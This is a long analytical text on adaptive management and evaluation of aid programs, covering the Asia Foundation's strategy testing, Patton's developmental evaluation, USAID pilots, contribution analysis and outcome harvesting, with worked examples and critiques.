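After Britain's merger created the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, LearnAdapt's staff quickly rewrote their guidance for the new ministry. In 2021 the ministry replaced the Smart Rules with a Programme Operating Framework that preserved much of the old system on paper, including the short list of rules and the Senior Responsible Owner.

Adaptive programs also depend on staff and money. *One battle after another* (Wood and Hill, 2026) compares Britain with Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which also folded their aid agencies into foreign ministries. In all four countries, experts left and aid came to serve diplomatic goals more closely. Later center-left governments never restored the agencies, and British aid is due to fall to 0.3% of national income by 2027–28. Wood and Hill are giving their judgment as aid specialists and did not measure program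 quality. Still, Christie and Green doubted that a few workshops could turn compliance-minded staff into people who can run an adaptive program, and a rulebook is unlikely to do it either.

The American break was much sharper. After a pause for what it called a review, the administration announced in early 2025 that it was ending about 83% of USAID's awards, according to Kenny and Collinson (2026) in *U.S. Foreign Assistance*. Only about 700 of the agency's 10,000 staff moved to the State Department. USAID officially closed that July, though it still exists in law.

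Dropping programs can be good adaptive management if someone has first reviewed how each one was doing. A transparency campaigner told Devex that officials had taken down the data such a review would need. In their *Open Letter on the Future of US Foreign Assistance* (2026), the career staff who had led USAID say they had welcomed the prospect of credible reform but got a rushed and opaque process. They had their own agency to defend, but if the records are gone, nobody can check whether ending a particular program was right.

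Many insiders did want reform. *What Would We Have Done Differently?* (Weisenfeld, 2026), a survey of them published by the Center for Global Development in October 2026, found that respondents thought USAID could produce important results but wasn't living up to its potential. Duke Today's *Finding Important Voices on USAID* (2026) reports that Weisenfeld, a former USAID official, surveyed more than 50 staff, most of whom had been there for at least two decades. They thought more strategic focus would have helped most, because the agency couldn't say no. It routinely ran 25 to 50 projects at once across half a dozen sectors, presumably in a single country, since it had thousands in all. Small bets like the manifesto's only help if someone has time to watch them and is willing to drop the ones that fail, so running many projects isn't enough.

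More than a quarter of respondents also warned against cutting supervision too aggressively. They preferred a simpler system that focused on results and allowed for changing local conditions. The survey covered 50-odd veterans, not junior staff or local partners, and it measured opinions about reform rather than its effects. Still, it suggests that experienced staff saw supervision and flexibility as compatible.

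The State Department now has less capacity for either. In the 17 months to June 2026, the administration made 518 new awards, or about 30 a month, compared with 217 a month in Biden's last year. It is unclear whether State has kept any of CLA's routines. Kenny and Collinson cite an estimate that each of its contracting officers is responsible for about $260 million in awards, four times the USAID figure for 2022. If an officer at USAID could spend one day a month on an award, an officer at State would have about two hours a month for an award of the same size. Contractors have already had to wait for payments, and they will probably wait longer for decisions on requests to change a plan.

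## Strategy testing: a scheduled review of the theory of change

USAID told its staff to hold regular "pause and reflect" sessions. The Asia Foundation, where Valters had found some offices reluctant to change their theories, developed its own routine, called strategy testing. Every few months, a program team spends a day going through its theory of change part by part and writing down what it is changing and why.

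The Foundation designed the routine for a group of programs that Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade began funding in 2012, with a grant of A$19.5 million. *Reflections on Implementing Politically Informed, Searching Programs* (Cole, Ladner and colleagues, 2016) explains that each program had to aim for an ambitious, concrete result on a small budget, usually within three years. The local team could choose its own approach and change it.

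### The procedure

In the first step described in *Strategy Testing* (Ladner, 2015), the team writes down its "best guess" in five parts: the problem, the people and interests that keep it going, the program's strategies, the intermediate outcomes these should produce, and the ultimate outcome. The tutoring charity might write that many twelve-year-olds are behind in reading because their teachers have no time to help them individually. It might then predict that if trained students tutor these children twice a week, the children will read better by July, and that as a result more of them will pass their exams at sixteen.

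The team also keeps a timeline of outside events, decisions, achievements and setbacks, with a note on what each means for the program. In April 2014, a team promoting hydropower in Nepal recorded that a Maoist party had publicly opposed foreign investment in the industry. The team noted that this would have little effect on policy but might lead to disruption at remote power plants.

The first review takes place about four months after the team writes the theory, and later ones follow every three or four months. Nixon, O'Donnell and colleagues (2024), in *The Strategy Testing Workbook*, the Foundation's newer guide, allow up to six. The team reads through the timeline and then asks questions about each part of the theory:

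- **Problem:** What more have we learned about it?
- **People and interests:** Who matters now, and what do they want?
- **Strategies:** Should we change or drop any, or add new ones?
- **Intermediate outcomes:** Are these still the right steps, and are they politically possible?
- **Ultimate outcome:** Does anything we have learned require us to adjust it?

Afterwards the team revises the theory, leaving the edits visible, and fills in a form. The team rates how much each part changed, from 0 (wording at most) to 3 (a near-complete rewrite), explains why, and notes any consequences for the budget or activities. In the Australian-funded programs, the Foundation's regional managers read these documents and sent back questions for the next review.

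Many teams also invite a "critical friend" who knows the program well enough to ask hard questions (Wild and colleagues' model logframe includes one too). This can be an outside expert or a Foundation employee from another team. The regional managers sometimes played this part, but they also decided how much money each program received, so teams had some reason to hide their doubts from them.

The newer guide uses theories at two levels. A program theory explains how the whole program should reach its goal, and each line of work has its own working theory for the next few months. Nixon and colleagues give the example of a program to include disabled people in society, with separate work on a national strategy, health centers, local prejudice and media coverage. If the health ministry loses interest, the team can drop the working theory for health centers and keep the other three. But the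 team also has to ask whether success in all four areas would do much for inclusion, which only the program theory covers.

Nixon and colleagues want the program theory to be abstract enough to fit lines of work that may be added later. This is convenient, but it risks the vagueness Weiss warned about, and a team may end up testing only the working theories.

### What teams changed

By August 2015, 16 programs in 10 countries had used strategy testing, and the Foundation had completed four rounds. Ladner found three common reasons for changing course: new information, outside events, and the program's own successes and setbacks.

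In Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia, a former city employee told a team working on trash collection that district politicians chaired many of the public waste companies. The team had suspected a conflict of interest and could now plan for resistance. In Nepal, an election brought in a government friendlier to India, which created new opportunities for the hydropower program.

Most of the changes Ladner describes were to strategies. The Ulaanbaatar team cut back its mentoring of a new city unit after deciding that the mentoring wasn't leading to the ultimate outcome. A team in Bangladesh was helping tanneries move to a site with a wastewater treatment plant. When the team learned that the benefits depended on running the plant properly, it added work on local management skills.

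Teams sometimes revised their intermediate outcomes too. In one review, the Nepal team rewrote almost all its strategies and replaced some general intermediate outcomes with more specific ones. Ultimate outcomes usually became narrower, if they changed at all. So these examples are mostly single-loop learning. Ladner doesn't report how often each kind of change occurred, although the Foundation could have counted them from the ratings on the forms.

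Eleven staff members from five country programs answered an internal survey. All found strategy testing useful, but only seven said it had made their program work quite or very differently. Ladner acknowledges that the reviews may just record changes a good team would have made anyway, and thinks they make more difference to less experienced staff. Cole and colleagues identify features that the more successful programs shared, but every program in the group had to hold the reviews, so holding them can't explain why some did better.

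### Four versions of a plan to clean up Phnom Penh

In Phnom Penh, the capital of Cambodia, 40% of residents had no garbage collection, according to The Asia Foundation's *Poor Waste Management Threatens Phnom Penh* (2016). The company CINTRI had held a monopoly on collection since 2003 under a 49-year contract (The Asia Foundation, 2015).

The Asia Foundation's *How Do You Make Aid Programs Truly Adaptive?* (2016), by three ODI researchers who followed the program, describes how its strategy changed. The assumptions in this table are inferred from the strategies:

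| Version | Strategy | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Improve relations between City Hall and the company | Better cooperation will lead to better collection |
| 2 | Help the company improve its service | The company can and will improve while it keeps its monopoly |
| 3 | Keep helping the company, but also try to end its monopoly | A few months will show which strategy is more promising |
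| 4 | Replace the monopoly with competition | Competing companies will collect more trash |

Denney, one of the researchers, attended the review that produced the third version. In *Of Sasquatches and Flexible Programming* (2015), she recalls that the program manager sketched the current strategies on a board and asked what the team was assuming. The monitoring results were mixed, and a pilot project wasn't working as intended. The team decided to pay for a small study to find out why. By evening it had also decided to try to end the monopoly while continuing to work with the company, and to compare the two strategies in a couple of months. The team now had to find legal expertise and new political contacts. One member said it felt as if someone had pulled the ground from under them.

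The team couldn't pursue both strategies indefinitely. Cole and colleagues explain that the team had an opportunity to argue publicly for changing the contract, but doing so would end any further work with the company. The team chose competition. Politics helped, because the ruling party had lost many seats in the 2013 election and the government wanted citizens to see improvements.

In February 2015, the Council of Ministers announced that it would review the contract and might revoke it. By August 2016, planners were working on a system in which different companies would serve different parts of the city, but the old contract was still in force. There was also no proof that changing it would improve collection.

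That last link was the hardest to test in the reviews. After a couple of months, the team could tell whether officials were willing to reconsider the monopoly, but not whether competition would get more trash off the streets. Three companies might do as poor a job in Phnom Penh as one had. Cole and colleagues concede that the three-year limit made it impractical to follow the programs' long-term effects.

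### What goes wrong

Nixon and colleagues list nine lessons from about a decade of strategy testing. One is that teams can hold the reviews without questioning anything. Some reviews turned into update meetings for the donor, and a team that doesn't follow up on a review can end up using it to justify what it was already doing. Without enough trust, even the critical friend may stop challenging the team.

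Other teams had nothing definite to review. Nixon and colleagues found that a weak theory of change led to an "anything goes" program. If the tutoring charity's theory were only that supporting young readers improves their lives, then tutoring, eye tests and a puppet show would all fit it, and the team couldn't rule any of them out in a review. Some teams instead had a theory so complicated that they didn't fully understand it.

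The timelines also had gaps, because teams found it much easier to record their own achievements than outside events that might affect the long-term outcome. Some teams tried to use the timeline as their main source of monitoring data and found it wasn't objective enough. Nixon and colleagues say that evidence on whether the theory holds usually has to come from the broader monitoring system.

Donors were another obstacle. Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United States and the European Union had all endorsed adaptive programs in some form, but their procurement, contracts and reporting caused much the same trouble as DFID's had. Some of the most successful teams relied on one sympathetic official and could lose momentum when that person changed jobs.

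*Dealing with Uncertainty* (Tyrrel and Cole, 2016) explains why donors prefer fixed plans. With a fixed plan, a donor knows what it is buying and when it will have to pay. The timing matters because most government aid agencies that fail to spend their budget one year get less the next. The Foundation's Australian grant eased this problem by covering many programs. If one stalled, the regional managers could move its money to another, so total spending stayed fairly predictable.

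### When to stay the course

A team that doubts its strategy can continue, stop or adjust it. Cole and colleagues point out that waiting too long wastes money, while changing too soon may mean giving up on something that was about to work. They found that managers usually had to decide with incomplete information, and that some decisions looked important only in hindsight. The ODI researchers report that the available measures were often inconclusive, so managers had to rely on their own judgment.

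Frequent reviews can make premature changes more likely. Suppose a strategy is working, but progress is uneven, so each review has a 10% chance of persuading the team to drop it by mistake. A three-year program has time for about ten reviews. If their errors are independent, the chance that the team drops the strategy at some point is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

If the team instead waits for two bad reviews in a row, the chance falls to about 8%, but a strategy that really is failing will run for at least three more months after the first bad review. Waiting is worthwhile when the strategy is cheap to continue and hard to restart.

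A team can also delay the choice by trying two strategies at once, as the Phnom Penh team did, but a small team then has less time and money for each.

### How it scores on the six tests

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dated theory | Pass | Each version has a date, and the team writes it before the next period's evidence comes in. |
| 2. Contrary evidence named | Weak | The original forms have no space for it. The 2024 guide suggests "clear stop/go points", but in the workplan. |
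| 3. Power to change the plan | Usually | Teams in the Australian-funded programs controlled their own plans and budgets, but other donors may not allow this. |
| 4. Could have come out otherwise | Partly | Monitoring data can disappoint a team, but its own impressions also count as evidence. |
| 5. Change recorded | Pass | The team keeps the old version, marks the changes and gives reasons. |
| 6. Checkable prediction | Partly | The theory names expected outcomes, but the original form doesn't ask for dates or figures for the intermediate ones. |

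Strategy testing is best at keeping records. A new manager can see what the team used to believe and why it changed its mind, which ICAI found was often difficult at DFID. The procedure is weaker on evidence, because Ladner deliberately counts the team's perceptions and insights. There is some reason to do so, since no survey would have revealed who chaired Ulaanbaatar's waste companies as quickly as a former employee did. But the team could check that tip. Its impression that its program is worthwhile is much less reliable, partly because its members' jobs may depend on the program.

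The review questions also focus on what has changed since the last version. This helps a team notice an election or a new minister, but the team may never notice a mistake that was in the theory from the beginning. If the tutoring charity was wrong to assume that better reading would raise exam results, nothing on its timeline would show it. The tutors would record good attendance and grateful parents, and every review could improve the tutoring without raising exam results.

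The best counterexample comes from Mongolia, where the Foundation opened a center in 2016 to train women to start businesses. It began a new project in 2020, this time with strategy testing. The reviews led the team to conclude that the earlier model had ignored structural obstacles such as the lack of start-up loans, so it began working with banks, which launched several products for women entrepreneurs. Reviews can therefore sometimes change the basic theory. But the team was criticizing an earlier project's model, which is easier than concluding that its own project should close. Nixon and colleagues also don't report whether the women's businesses did any better.

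A team could reduce this weakness by adding a question to the form about what result, by what date, would make it give up the whole program. Someone outside the team should measure that result. In Phnom Penh, this might have meant counting the households that had their trash collected, before and after the reform. The Foundation would have had to keep counting after the three-year program ended.

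## Developmental evaluation for programs still being invented

Developmental evaluation is for programs whose staff are still working out what to do, and so have no settled theory of change to test. An evaluator joins the team and questions its thinking all year round. The Asia Foundation's teams, by contrast, reviewed their own theories every few months, sometimes with a critical friend.

Michael Quinn Patton, a former president of the American Evaluation Association, came up with developmental evaluation in an awkward meeting. Patton (2010) recalls in *Developmental Evaluation Defined and Positioned* that he had a five-year contract to evaluate a program for community leaders in rural Minnesota. For the first half, he gave the staff feedback, and they changed their recruitment, curriculum and exercises in response. Then, at the meeting, he told them the changes had to stop. He was to spend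 the second half judging whether the program worked, and he thought he could only do that if every new group got the same program.

The staff protested that they expected to keep adapting, because immigrants were moving into the area and the internet was arriving. The director asked whether this was all evaluators had to offer. Patton, playing for time, suggested "developmental evaluation", which he explained as evaluation where you keep developing. He and two colleagues joined the program's design team and stayed for more than six years. They never wrote a final report or delivered an overall verdict.

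Patton (2021), in *Emergent Developmental Evaluation Developments*, dates the first article on developmental evaluation to 1992, followed by another in 1994 and a book in 2011. By then he had a fuller definition, in which the evaluator helps people develop an innovation in a complex, changing environment by asking evaluative questions and supplying data soon enough to affect their decisions.

### Improving, judging and developing

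Evaluators already distinguished formative from summative evaluation. A formative evaluation improves a program, originally to get it ready for a summative evaluation, which judges whether the program works. Patton quotes the evaluator Bob Stake: when the cook tastes the soup, that's formative, and when the guests taste it, that's summative. Patton adds that developmental evaluation starts earlier, when the cook is at the market wondering what to make.

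A formative evaluator might watch a charity's tutors at work and suggest better reading exercises. A summative evaluator would find out whether tutored pupils read better than others, so that a funder could decide whether to pay for more tutoring. The charity would want a developmental evaluator if it knew only that some twelve-year-olds read badly and was still choosing between tutors, glasses and help for parents.

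Patton also distinguishes improving a program from developing it, which means making it different. *Developmental Evaluation* (Guijt, Kusters and colleagues, 2012), a report on a seminar he gave in the Netherlands, includes his example of a job program designed for men. A change in the welfare system sent many women looking for work, and soon half the participants were women, who needed child care. The staff then had to design a program for both men and women.

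### Why complexity matters

Patton calls a system complex if it has many parts that affect one another and nobody controls it. A program faces a complex situation when people don't know what will work and disagree about what to do. He lists six features of complex systems. They overlap a good deal, and three of them explain most of his distrust of fixed theories.

Small events can have large effects. At the seminar, he described an evening program for poor adults who wanted to finish high school. A student's car breaks down and she can't afford the repair. She takes the bus and gets to work late, loses her job and then her home, and stops coming to class.

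Unplanned patterns can also emerge. In one wilderness leadership program, thirty university administrators split into fast and slow walkers within an hour. The two groups lasted all year and shaped what people got out of the program.

Finally, people adapt. If the police set up a task force against a gang, the gang changes its methods, and the task force has to change too.

Patton concludes that a team in this position can't usefully specify its outcomes and causal chain in advance. He thinks trying to is harmful, because staff stop exploring and work towards the targets instead. He also calls counterfactuals (accounts of what would have happened without the program) "meaningless" under complexity, because too many things interact.

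The first conclusion is too strong for many programs. The evening school's staff can't predict whose car will break down, but they can predict that money trouble will make some students drop out. They can then check whether an emergency fund keeps more students enrolled.

Patton's claim about counterfactuals is wrong as a general rule. Random assignment is useful precisely when there are too many influences to list, because chance tends to spread them evenly across the groups. Guijt and colleagues report that Patton himself cited Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, which ran randomized trials of four versions of a message and kept changing the design. His claim is stronger where there is nothing to randomize, as with a single national network, or where a result from one town may not hold in the next.

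### What the embedded evaluator does

At the start, the evaluator asks what the team is assuming and how it would find out if those assumptions were wrong. This is a good time to ask, because a study at Canada's International Development Research Centre found that most of the important learning in five-year programs took place in the first nine months, well before the midterm review. Staff never recorded much of it.

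As the work goes on, the evaluator collects data by whatever method suits the question and reports back within days or a couple of weeks. She also tracks what the team intended to do, what it dropped and what it took up instead. In Minneapolis, Patton asked the staff of a coaching program for low-income men what had changed in the past three months. Some coaches had been giving bus passes to everyone, while others had asked the men to apply for them. The program had since adopted one rule for everyone. The coaches were surprised to realize that their program had gone from flexible to rule-based, which altered their theory of change.

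Patton hopes such questions will lead to double-loop learning. He gives the example of military doctors early in the Iraq War, who were good at saving soldiers' sight but began to ask why there were so many eye injuries. The soldiers told them their protective goggles were too ugly to wear. The army issued better-looking ones, and injuries fell.

The evaluator may even revise the baseline, the measurement that later results are compared with. Patton defends this by arguing that people often lie to evaluators they have just met, for instance about drug use. Suppose 20% of participants admit to using drugs in the first interview. A few months later, when they trust the evaluator, 40% say they were using drugs at the start. If 30% report using them at the end of the year, drug use has risen compared with the first baseline but fallen compared with the second. The second baseline may well be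 more accurate, but it also makes the program look better, so the evaluator should report both, along with the date and reason for the change.

### Purposes old and new

Patton originally gave developmental evaluation five purposes:

- to help a program keep adapting as conditions change;
- to carry principles that worked elsewhere into a new setting;
- to support a rapid response to a disaster;
- to shape a new idea until it is ready for formative and summative evaluation; and
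- to support changes to a whole system, for example by treating homelessness as a failure of housing.

In 2021 he added five more. He called one of them, helping programs adapt to a crisis, "the big development". His main example was the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, which hired an outside team to study its response to COVID-19 while the pandemic was still going on. The team asked how well the agency's systems and procedures had adapted, and combined lessons from separate internal reviews.

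This purpose overlaps with the original one about disasters, but Patton applies it much more widely. In March 2020 he wrote that "All evaluators must now become developmental evaluators", though ten years earlier he had insisted that the approach had a small and demanding niche. The earlier view seems right, because many programs that adapted to the pandemic kept their aims and most of their methods. For example, a charity that moved its tutoring to video calls could still have tested whether pupils learned to read.

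### Three pilots at USAID

Patton (2016) sets out eight principles in *State of the Art and Practice of Developmental Evaluation*. A practitioner had told him that people who claimed to be doing developmental evaluation usually weren't. He expects to see all eight principles at work in any genuine case, though they are not a procedure.

*Developmental Evaluation in Theory versus Practice* (Esper, Fatehi and Baylor, 2021) used them to assess three pilots that a consortium ran for USAID between 2016 and 2019. The three researchers belonged to the consortium but did not carry out the evaluations. Each pilot had one full-time evaluator, and an administrator outside the team supported her.

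The first pilot was in Cambodia, where nearly 60 organizations were trying to get more children into safe family care. The evaluator worked from a partner's office in Phnom Penh for over a year. She observed meetings, interviewed and surveyed the partners, and wrote case studies on how relationships among them affected the work.

In the second pilot, an evaluator joined USAID's innovation hub in Washington. The hub promoted new ideas within the agency, and she studied which of them lasted and why. She met the teams every week to go over the data and helped them plan how to end their involvement. USAID extended the pilot twice.

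The third was meant to help a large USAID bureau manage its knowledge better, but it never got past the start-up phase. The evaluator arrived in December 2018, just before what was then the longest government shutdown in American history. Everyone then had to work from home during office renovations, and the agency was reorganizing. Leaders left, nobody decided which team she should join, and staff treated her as extra help for one-off tasks.

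| Principle | What it asks for | Cambodia | Innovation hub | Bureau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental purpose | The evaluation supports something still taking shape | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Evaluation rigor | The evaluator questions assumptions and gathers sound data | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Utilization focus | The intended people use the findings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Innovation niche | The team has really agreed to innovate | Yes | Yes | No |
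| Complexity perspective | The evaluation allows for unpredictable change | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Systems thinking | The evaluator studies how people and organizations relate | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Co-creation | The evaluator and the team develop the work together | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Timely feedback | Findings arrive in time to use | Partly | Yes | Partly |

In Cambodia, the evaluation fell short on the last two principles because USAID sometimes wanted to see the data before the partners did. This slowed the feedback and probably made it harder for the partners to trust the evaluator. The ratings are generous, since the bureau's evaluation was rated as "partly" meeting six of the eight principles even though it barely began.

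Esper and colleagues counted 17 outcomes in Cambodia and 22 at the innovation hub. The outcomes in Cambodia were mostly changes in rules and institutions or in relations between partners, while most of those at the hub were changes in what people knew or in the teams' strategies. Of the 39 outcomes, the researchers judged 28 positive in the short term, nine mixed and two negative. In a survey at the hub, 11 of 15 participants called the approach much better than more traditional evaluation.

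These counts show little more than that people in two organizations used what the evaluators found. The counts include products of the evaluations. They come mainly from the evaluators' own monthly logs and interviews, and the researchers checked only some of the outcomes with other people. They treated the rest as confirmed because the outcomes were connected, but a connection between outcomes doesn't confirm that each one happened. The counts also don't measure whether more Cambodian children were living in families.

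The third pilot is the most instructive. It began with strong staff support, and the bureau faced considerable uncertainty, the condition for which Patton recommends the approach. Patton told the consortium that a developmental evaluation also needs "a coherent organizational context", including well-defined goals. The organization therefore has to be fairly stable even while the program is changing. Esper and colleagues advise checking support throughout the evaluation and ending it early if too much of that support disappears.

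### Adaptive Evaluation

In *Adaptive Evaluation*, Gokhale and Walton (2023) propose a related approach that relies more on explicit hypotheses. Evaluators first work with the people involved to map how a system functions, including who has power and where change gets blocked. They then build a theory of change whose steps they can test against data. Finally, they use the results to inform the program's design and repeat the cycle.

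Patton also wants innovators to form and test hypotheses, and he allows any method, including randomized trials. Gokhale and Walton differ from him mostly in emphasis. They offer more guidance on which method to use at each stage, and they pay more attention to what happens when a local success spreads. They would use a randomized trial to answer a specific question within a larger study. Where a trial isn't feasible, they would use process tracing, which checks a causal explanation against the evidence we would expect to find if it were true.

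Developmental evaluators don't fix the hypotheses or the outcomes in advance. Women's groups, for example, may take years to give members more say over their lives. The change might appear in household decisions, freedom to travel or voting, and nobody can be sure which, so an evaluator who committed to one measure could miss it.

But an evaluator who tests many outcomes can mistake chance results for real effects. If the groups have no effect and she tests ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look like a success. She can guard against this by writing down any apparent success as a new hypothesis and testing it on groups she hasn't yet studied. A false positive would then have only a 5% chance of passing the second test.

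Gokhale and Walton concede that changing hypotheses makes statistical tests harder in any one period, but argue that it makes the evaluation more useful for understanding change. They call the approach more comprehensive than Patton's, which they see as concentrating on innovation. That claim is about coverage and doesn't show that programs do better with the approach. Their paper sets out the theory behind it, and four such evaluations were under way in India and Brazil when they wrote.

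### Can an insider judge the program?

An evaluator who has spent two years helping to design a program will find it hard to say that the program should close, especially if she would lose her job too. Patton accepts part of this objection. According to Guijt and colleagues, he says that a developmental evaluator can't also be the independent external evaluator.

He replies that closeness makes people more honest. His brother died of AIDS, so he tells people who run HIV programs that he shares their values and badly wants them to succeed, but doesn't share their assumptions. He thinks they will therefore take tougher criticism from him. This is plausible, and a team may well tell an insider things it would hide from a visitor. But closeness doesn't prevent the evaluator from coming to share the team's assumptions. One of the USAID evaluators valued having a colleague outside the team to tell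 her when things were "getting personal".

Patton's better answer is to divide the work as in accounting, where an insider keeps the books and an outsider audits them. He adds that programs that claim more need more outside checking.

### Testing something that keeps changing

The Minnesota program ran for years without a summative evaluation. Patton wrote in Nonprofit Quarterly that innovators like these never expect one, because neither the program nor the world will stay the same for long enough. The obvious objection is that a program nobody ever tests could be useless for decades.

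Patton points out that the foundation's board still had to decide whether to continue the funding, and that it used the evaluators' records to decide. But those records came from people on the design team, and he mentions no comparison with similar people who hadn't taken part.

He was partly wrong that February when he told the staff he could credit results to the program only if it stayed the same. Suppose 60 people apply each year for 30 places and the program chooses by lottery. After six years, an evaluator could compare the 180 people who got a place with the 180 who didn't, and see how many in each group had gone on to lead something in their towns. Even if the curriculum had changed every year, the comparison would show whether the program made a difference as this team ran it, though not which version another state should copy.

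### Complexity as an excuse

If nobody can predict what a program will do, a team can explain away any result. Some of Patton's own statements could be used to justify this. In Nonprofit Quarterly he wrote that the criteria for what is desirable may be "always subject to change", that change is not necessarily improvement, and that for innovators with strong values the highest form of accountability is internal.

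The same article praises Hope Community, a housing group in Minneapolis that received an unexpected check for $500,000 when it had a vision for a "Children's Village" but no detailed plan. The group once bought a house and soon sold it. Its leaders say they got their money back, learned about the block and found one of their best tenant leaders. The purchase may have been a good decision, but we can't judge that from the lessons, because almost any purchase would have taught them something.

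Patton defends developmental evaluation by saying that its evaluators insist on testing ideas against reality. He lets a team redefine its aims only if it documents which assumptions turned out to be false, and he advises against using the approach where important people won't listen to bad news. Documentation satisfies the fifth of the six tests for a disciplined revision but not the second, because the team hasn't said beforehand what would count against its idea.

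Even in a complex situation, a team can do that over short periods. Hope Community, for example, could have written down what it wanted from the house within six months. If too many forces were at work for a bad year to count against the program, the team should be equally cautious about taking credit for a good one.

### When to run a summative test

Patton regards formative and summative evaluation as the normal next steps for an idea that has settled into a model others might copy. A team should probably arrange a summative test once any of these is true:

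1. It has stopped making major changes, so new participants get much the same program as the last ones.
2. It wants to expand, or someone else wants to copy it.
3. It is telling funders or the public that the program works.

Testing too early is also a mistake. Evaluators first separated formative from summative evaluation partly because people had been judging programs before staff had worked out how to run them. But a team that enjoys inventing may never feel ready, so it should agree with its funder at the start on a date for deciding whether to test.

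Suppose that after two years of experiments the tutoring charity tests every pupil's eyesight, gives glasses to those who need them and tutors the rest. It now wants to work in 100 schools. It could choose 50 by lottery to start this year and have the others wait. An outside evaluator should then compare reading scores between the two groups. The embedded evaluator can hand over her dated notes on what the charity tried and why it stopped, but she shouldn't judge the results.

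## Contribution analysis, process tracing and outcome harvesting

The tutoring charity can use a lottery to test its work in 100 schools, but it can't test its lobbying that way, because there is only one education ministry. Suppose the eye tests went so well that the charity wants the ministry to pay for them in every school. It sends officials its figures, briefs the minister's advisers and persuades a member of parliament to ask questions. Eighteen months later, the ministry announces free eye tests for all twelve-year-olds. By then the opticians' association has run its own campaign, a documentary has shown children squinting at the board, and an election has brought in a new minister. The charity has to decide whether to campaign again, so it wants to know whether this campaign made any difference.

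SAVI's partners in Nigeria and the trash program in Phnom Penh were in much the same position. Evaluators have developed several methods for this situation. Contribution analysis starts from the program's theory of change and checks it link by link, while outcome harvesting starts from whatever has changed and works back to the program. Evaluators can add process tracing to either method to measure how strongly a piece of evidence supports one explanation over another.

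### Attribution and contribution

An attribution claim states how much of a change a program caused. To support one, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the program, usually from a comparison group. A contribution claim states only that the program was one of the causes.

John Mayne, the Canadian evaluator who introduced contribution analysis in 1999, later gave the weaker claim a fairly exact meaning. BetterEvaluation's *Remembering John Mayne* explains that a program contributes if it is a necessary part of a package of causes that together brought about the change. Perhaps the charity's figures, a sympathetic minister and a budget surplus were together enough to get the eye tests. If the minister and the surplus would not have been enough without the figures, the charity contributed.

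Contribution analysis works without a comparison group, but it still relies on counterfactuals. Calling the figures necessary to the package is a claim about what would have happened without them. Mayne's statement that the method "does not involve a counterfactual-based argument" (quoted in Nielsen and Lemire, 2026, *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*) is therefore misleading.

A contribution may also have made little difference. The opticians might have won the same eye tests a month later through a different package of causes. Suppose the tests are worth $5 million to the pupils. If the campaign raised the chance of getting them from 10% to 60%, its expected value was $2.5 million, but if it raised the chance from 50% to 52%, that value was $100,000. The charity could find good evidence of a contribution in either case, but a funder choosing between campaigns needs to know which case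 it is. Nielsen and Lemire describe attempts by Giel Ton, Mayne and others to rank the causes of a change or score their importance. These methods may help, but they still rely on someone's judgment of what would have happened otherwise.

### Mayne's six steps

Here is how the charity could apply contribution analysis to its campaign:

1. Set out the cause-and-effect question. Did the charity's figures and briefings help persuade the ministry, and if so, how?
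2. Develop the theory of change and list the risks to it. In the charity's theory, officials read the figures, believed them and put a proposal to the minister, who found the money. The main rival explanations are the opticians' campaign and a promise the minister made before the election.
3. Gather the existing evidence on each link. The charity has emails in which officials ask for its figures, and the budget shows when the money appeared.
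4. Assemble the contribution story and look for its weak points. Nothing yet shows that anyone used the figures after receiving them.
5. Seek more evidence on the weak points. An evaluator interviews the official who drafted the proposal and asks to see the drafts.
6. Revise and strengthen the story. The drafts contain the charity's estimate of what an eye test costs but nothing about the effect on reading. The charity changes its theory to give more weight to costs.

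The evaluator can then repeat the process from the fourth step, or stop early. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* warns that finishing may have no value if a significant contribution isn't plausible. Here, a significant contribution would be implausible if the money had been in the budget before the charity sent its first email.

In 2011 Mayne set five conditions for inferring that a program contributed to a result. The theory must be plausible, the program must have been carried out as planned, and evidence must confirm the main links. The evaluator must also account for other influences and disprove alternative explanations. The second condition is awkward for adaptive programs. In *Supporting adaptive management*, Pasanen and Barnett (2019) note that contribution analysis works best when the theory is fairly clear and there is little room to vary how the program is carried out.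 They suggest using it midway through a program to check and revise the theory.

Nielsen and Lemire cite an early case from Fiji, published in 2007, in which using contribution analysis to monitor outcomes led to an improved theory of change. They reviewed Mayne's own work and 33 articles that other evaluators published in evaluation journals between 2001 and 2023. Most of the case studies call the method useful, but the writers had usually applied it themselves. But Vaessen and Raimondo, after trying it on UNESCO's prizes in 2012, concluded that it had not matured into a rigorous way of evaluating impact.

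The method also takes a lot of work. Delahais and Toulemonde, two evaluators with five years' experience of it, wrote that they could not promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions. An evaluator therefore has to choose which links to test, and should probably choose the ones the team is least sure of. If she tests whether officials received the emails but not whether they used the figures, she will get an encouraging answer from which the charity learns very little.

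### Starting from what changed

*Outcome Harvesting* (Wilson-Grau and Britt, 2012) starts with outcomes, at the end of the causal chain. It defines an outcome as a change in what a person, group or institution does, including its relationships and policies. Greater awareness doesn't count until somebody acts differently because of it.

First, the evaluators, called harvesters, agree with the people who will use the findings on which questions to answer. The harvesters then go through reports, press releases and interviews and draft short descriptions of who changed what, when and where, and how the program contributed.

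In the third step, the harvesters send the drafts to the program's staff with questions. One draft credited an organization's 2008 report on money for women's rights with inspiring a new American fund. The harvester asked who had created the fund and whether the organization had done anything more active to bring it about. Staff can also add outcomes that the harvesters missed.

Fourth, the harvesters ask people outside the program who know about the change whether they agree with the description. Finally, they sort the outcomes to look for patterns that answer the original questions, and help the users discuss how to respond.

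Outcome harvesting catches unplanned results because the harvesters ask what has changed before they ask what the program intended. A charity that tracked only the number of eye tests might not notice that schools had started using its screening forms to check pupils' hearing, or that some schools had dismissed their nurses because the ministry now paid for the tests. A harvester would record both changes if someone she talked to knew about them.

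Evaluators have used outcome harvesting on some large programs. In one case, a team of three collected 653 outcomes from 61 organizations funded by a UN trust fund on violence against women. At Oxfam Novib, a Dutch aid organization, a harvest covering a €22 million program produced nearly 200 outcomes and a 400-page document.

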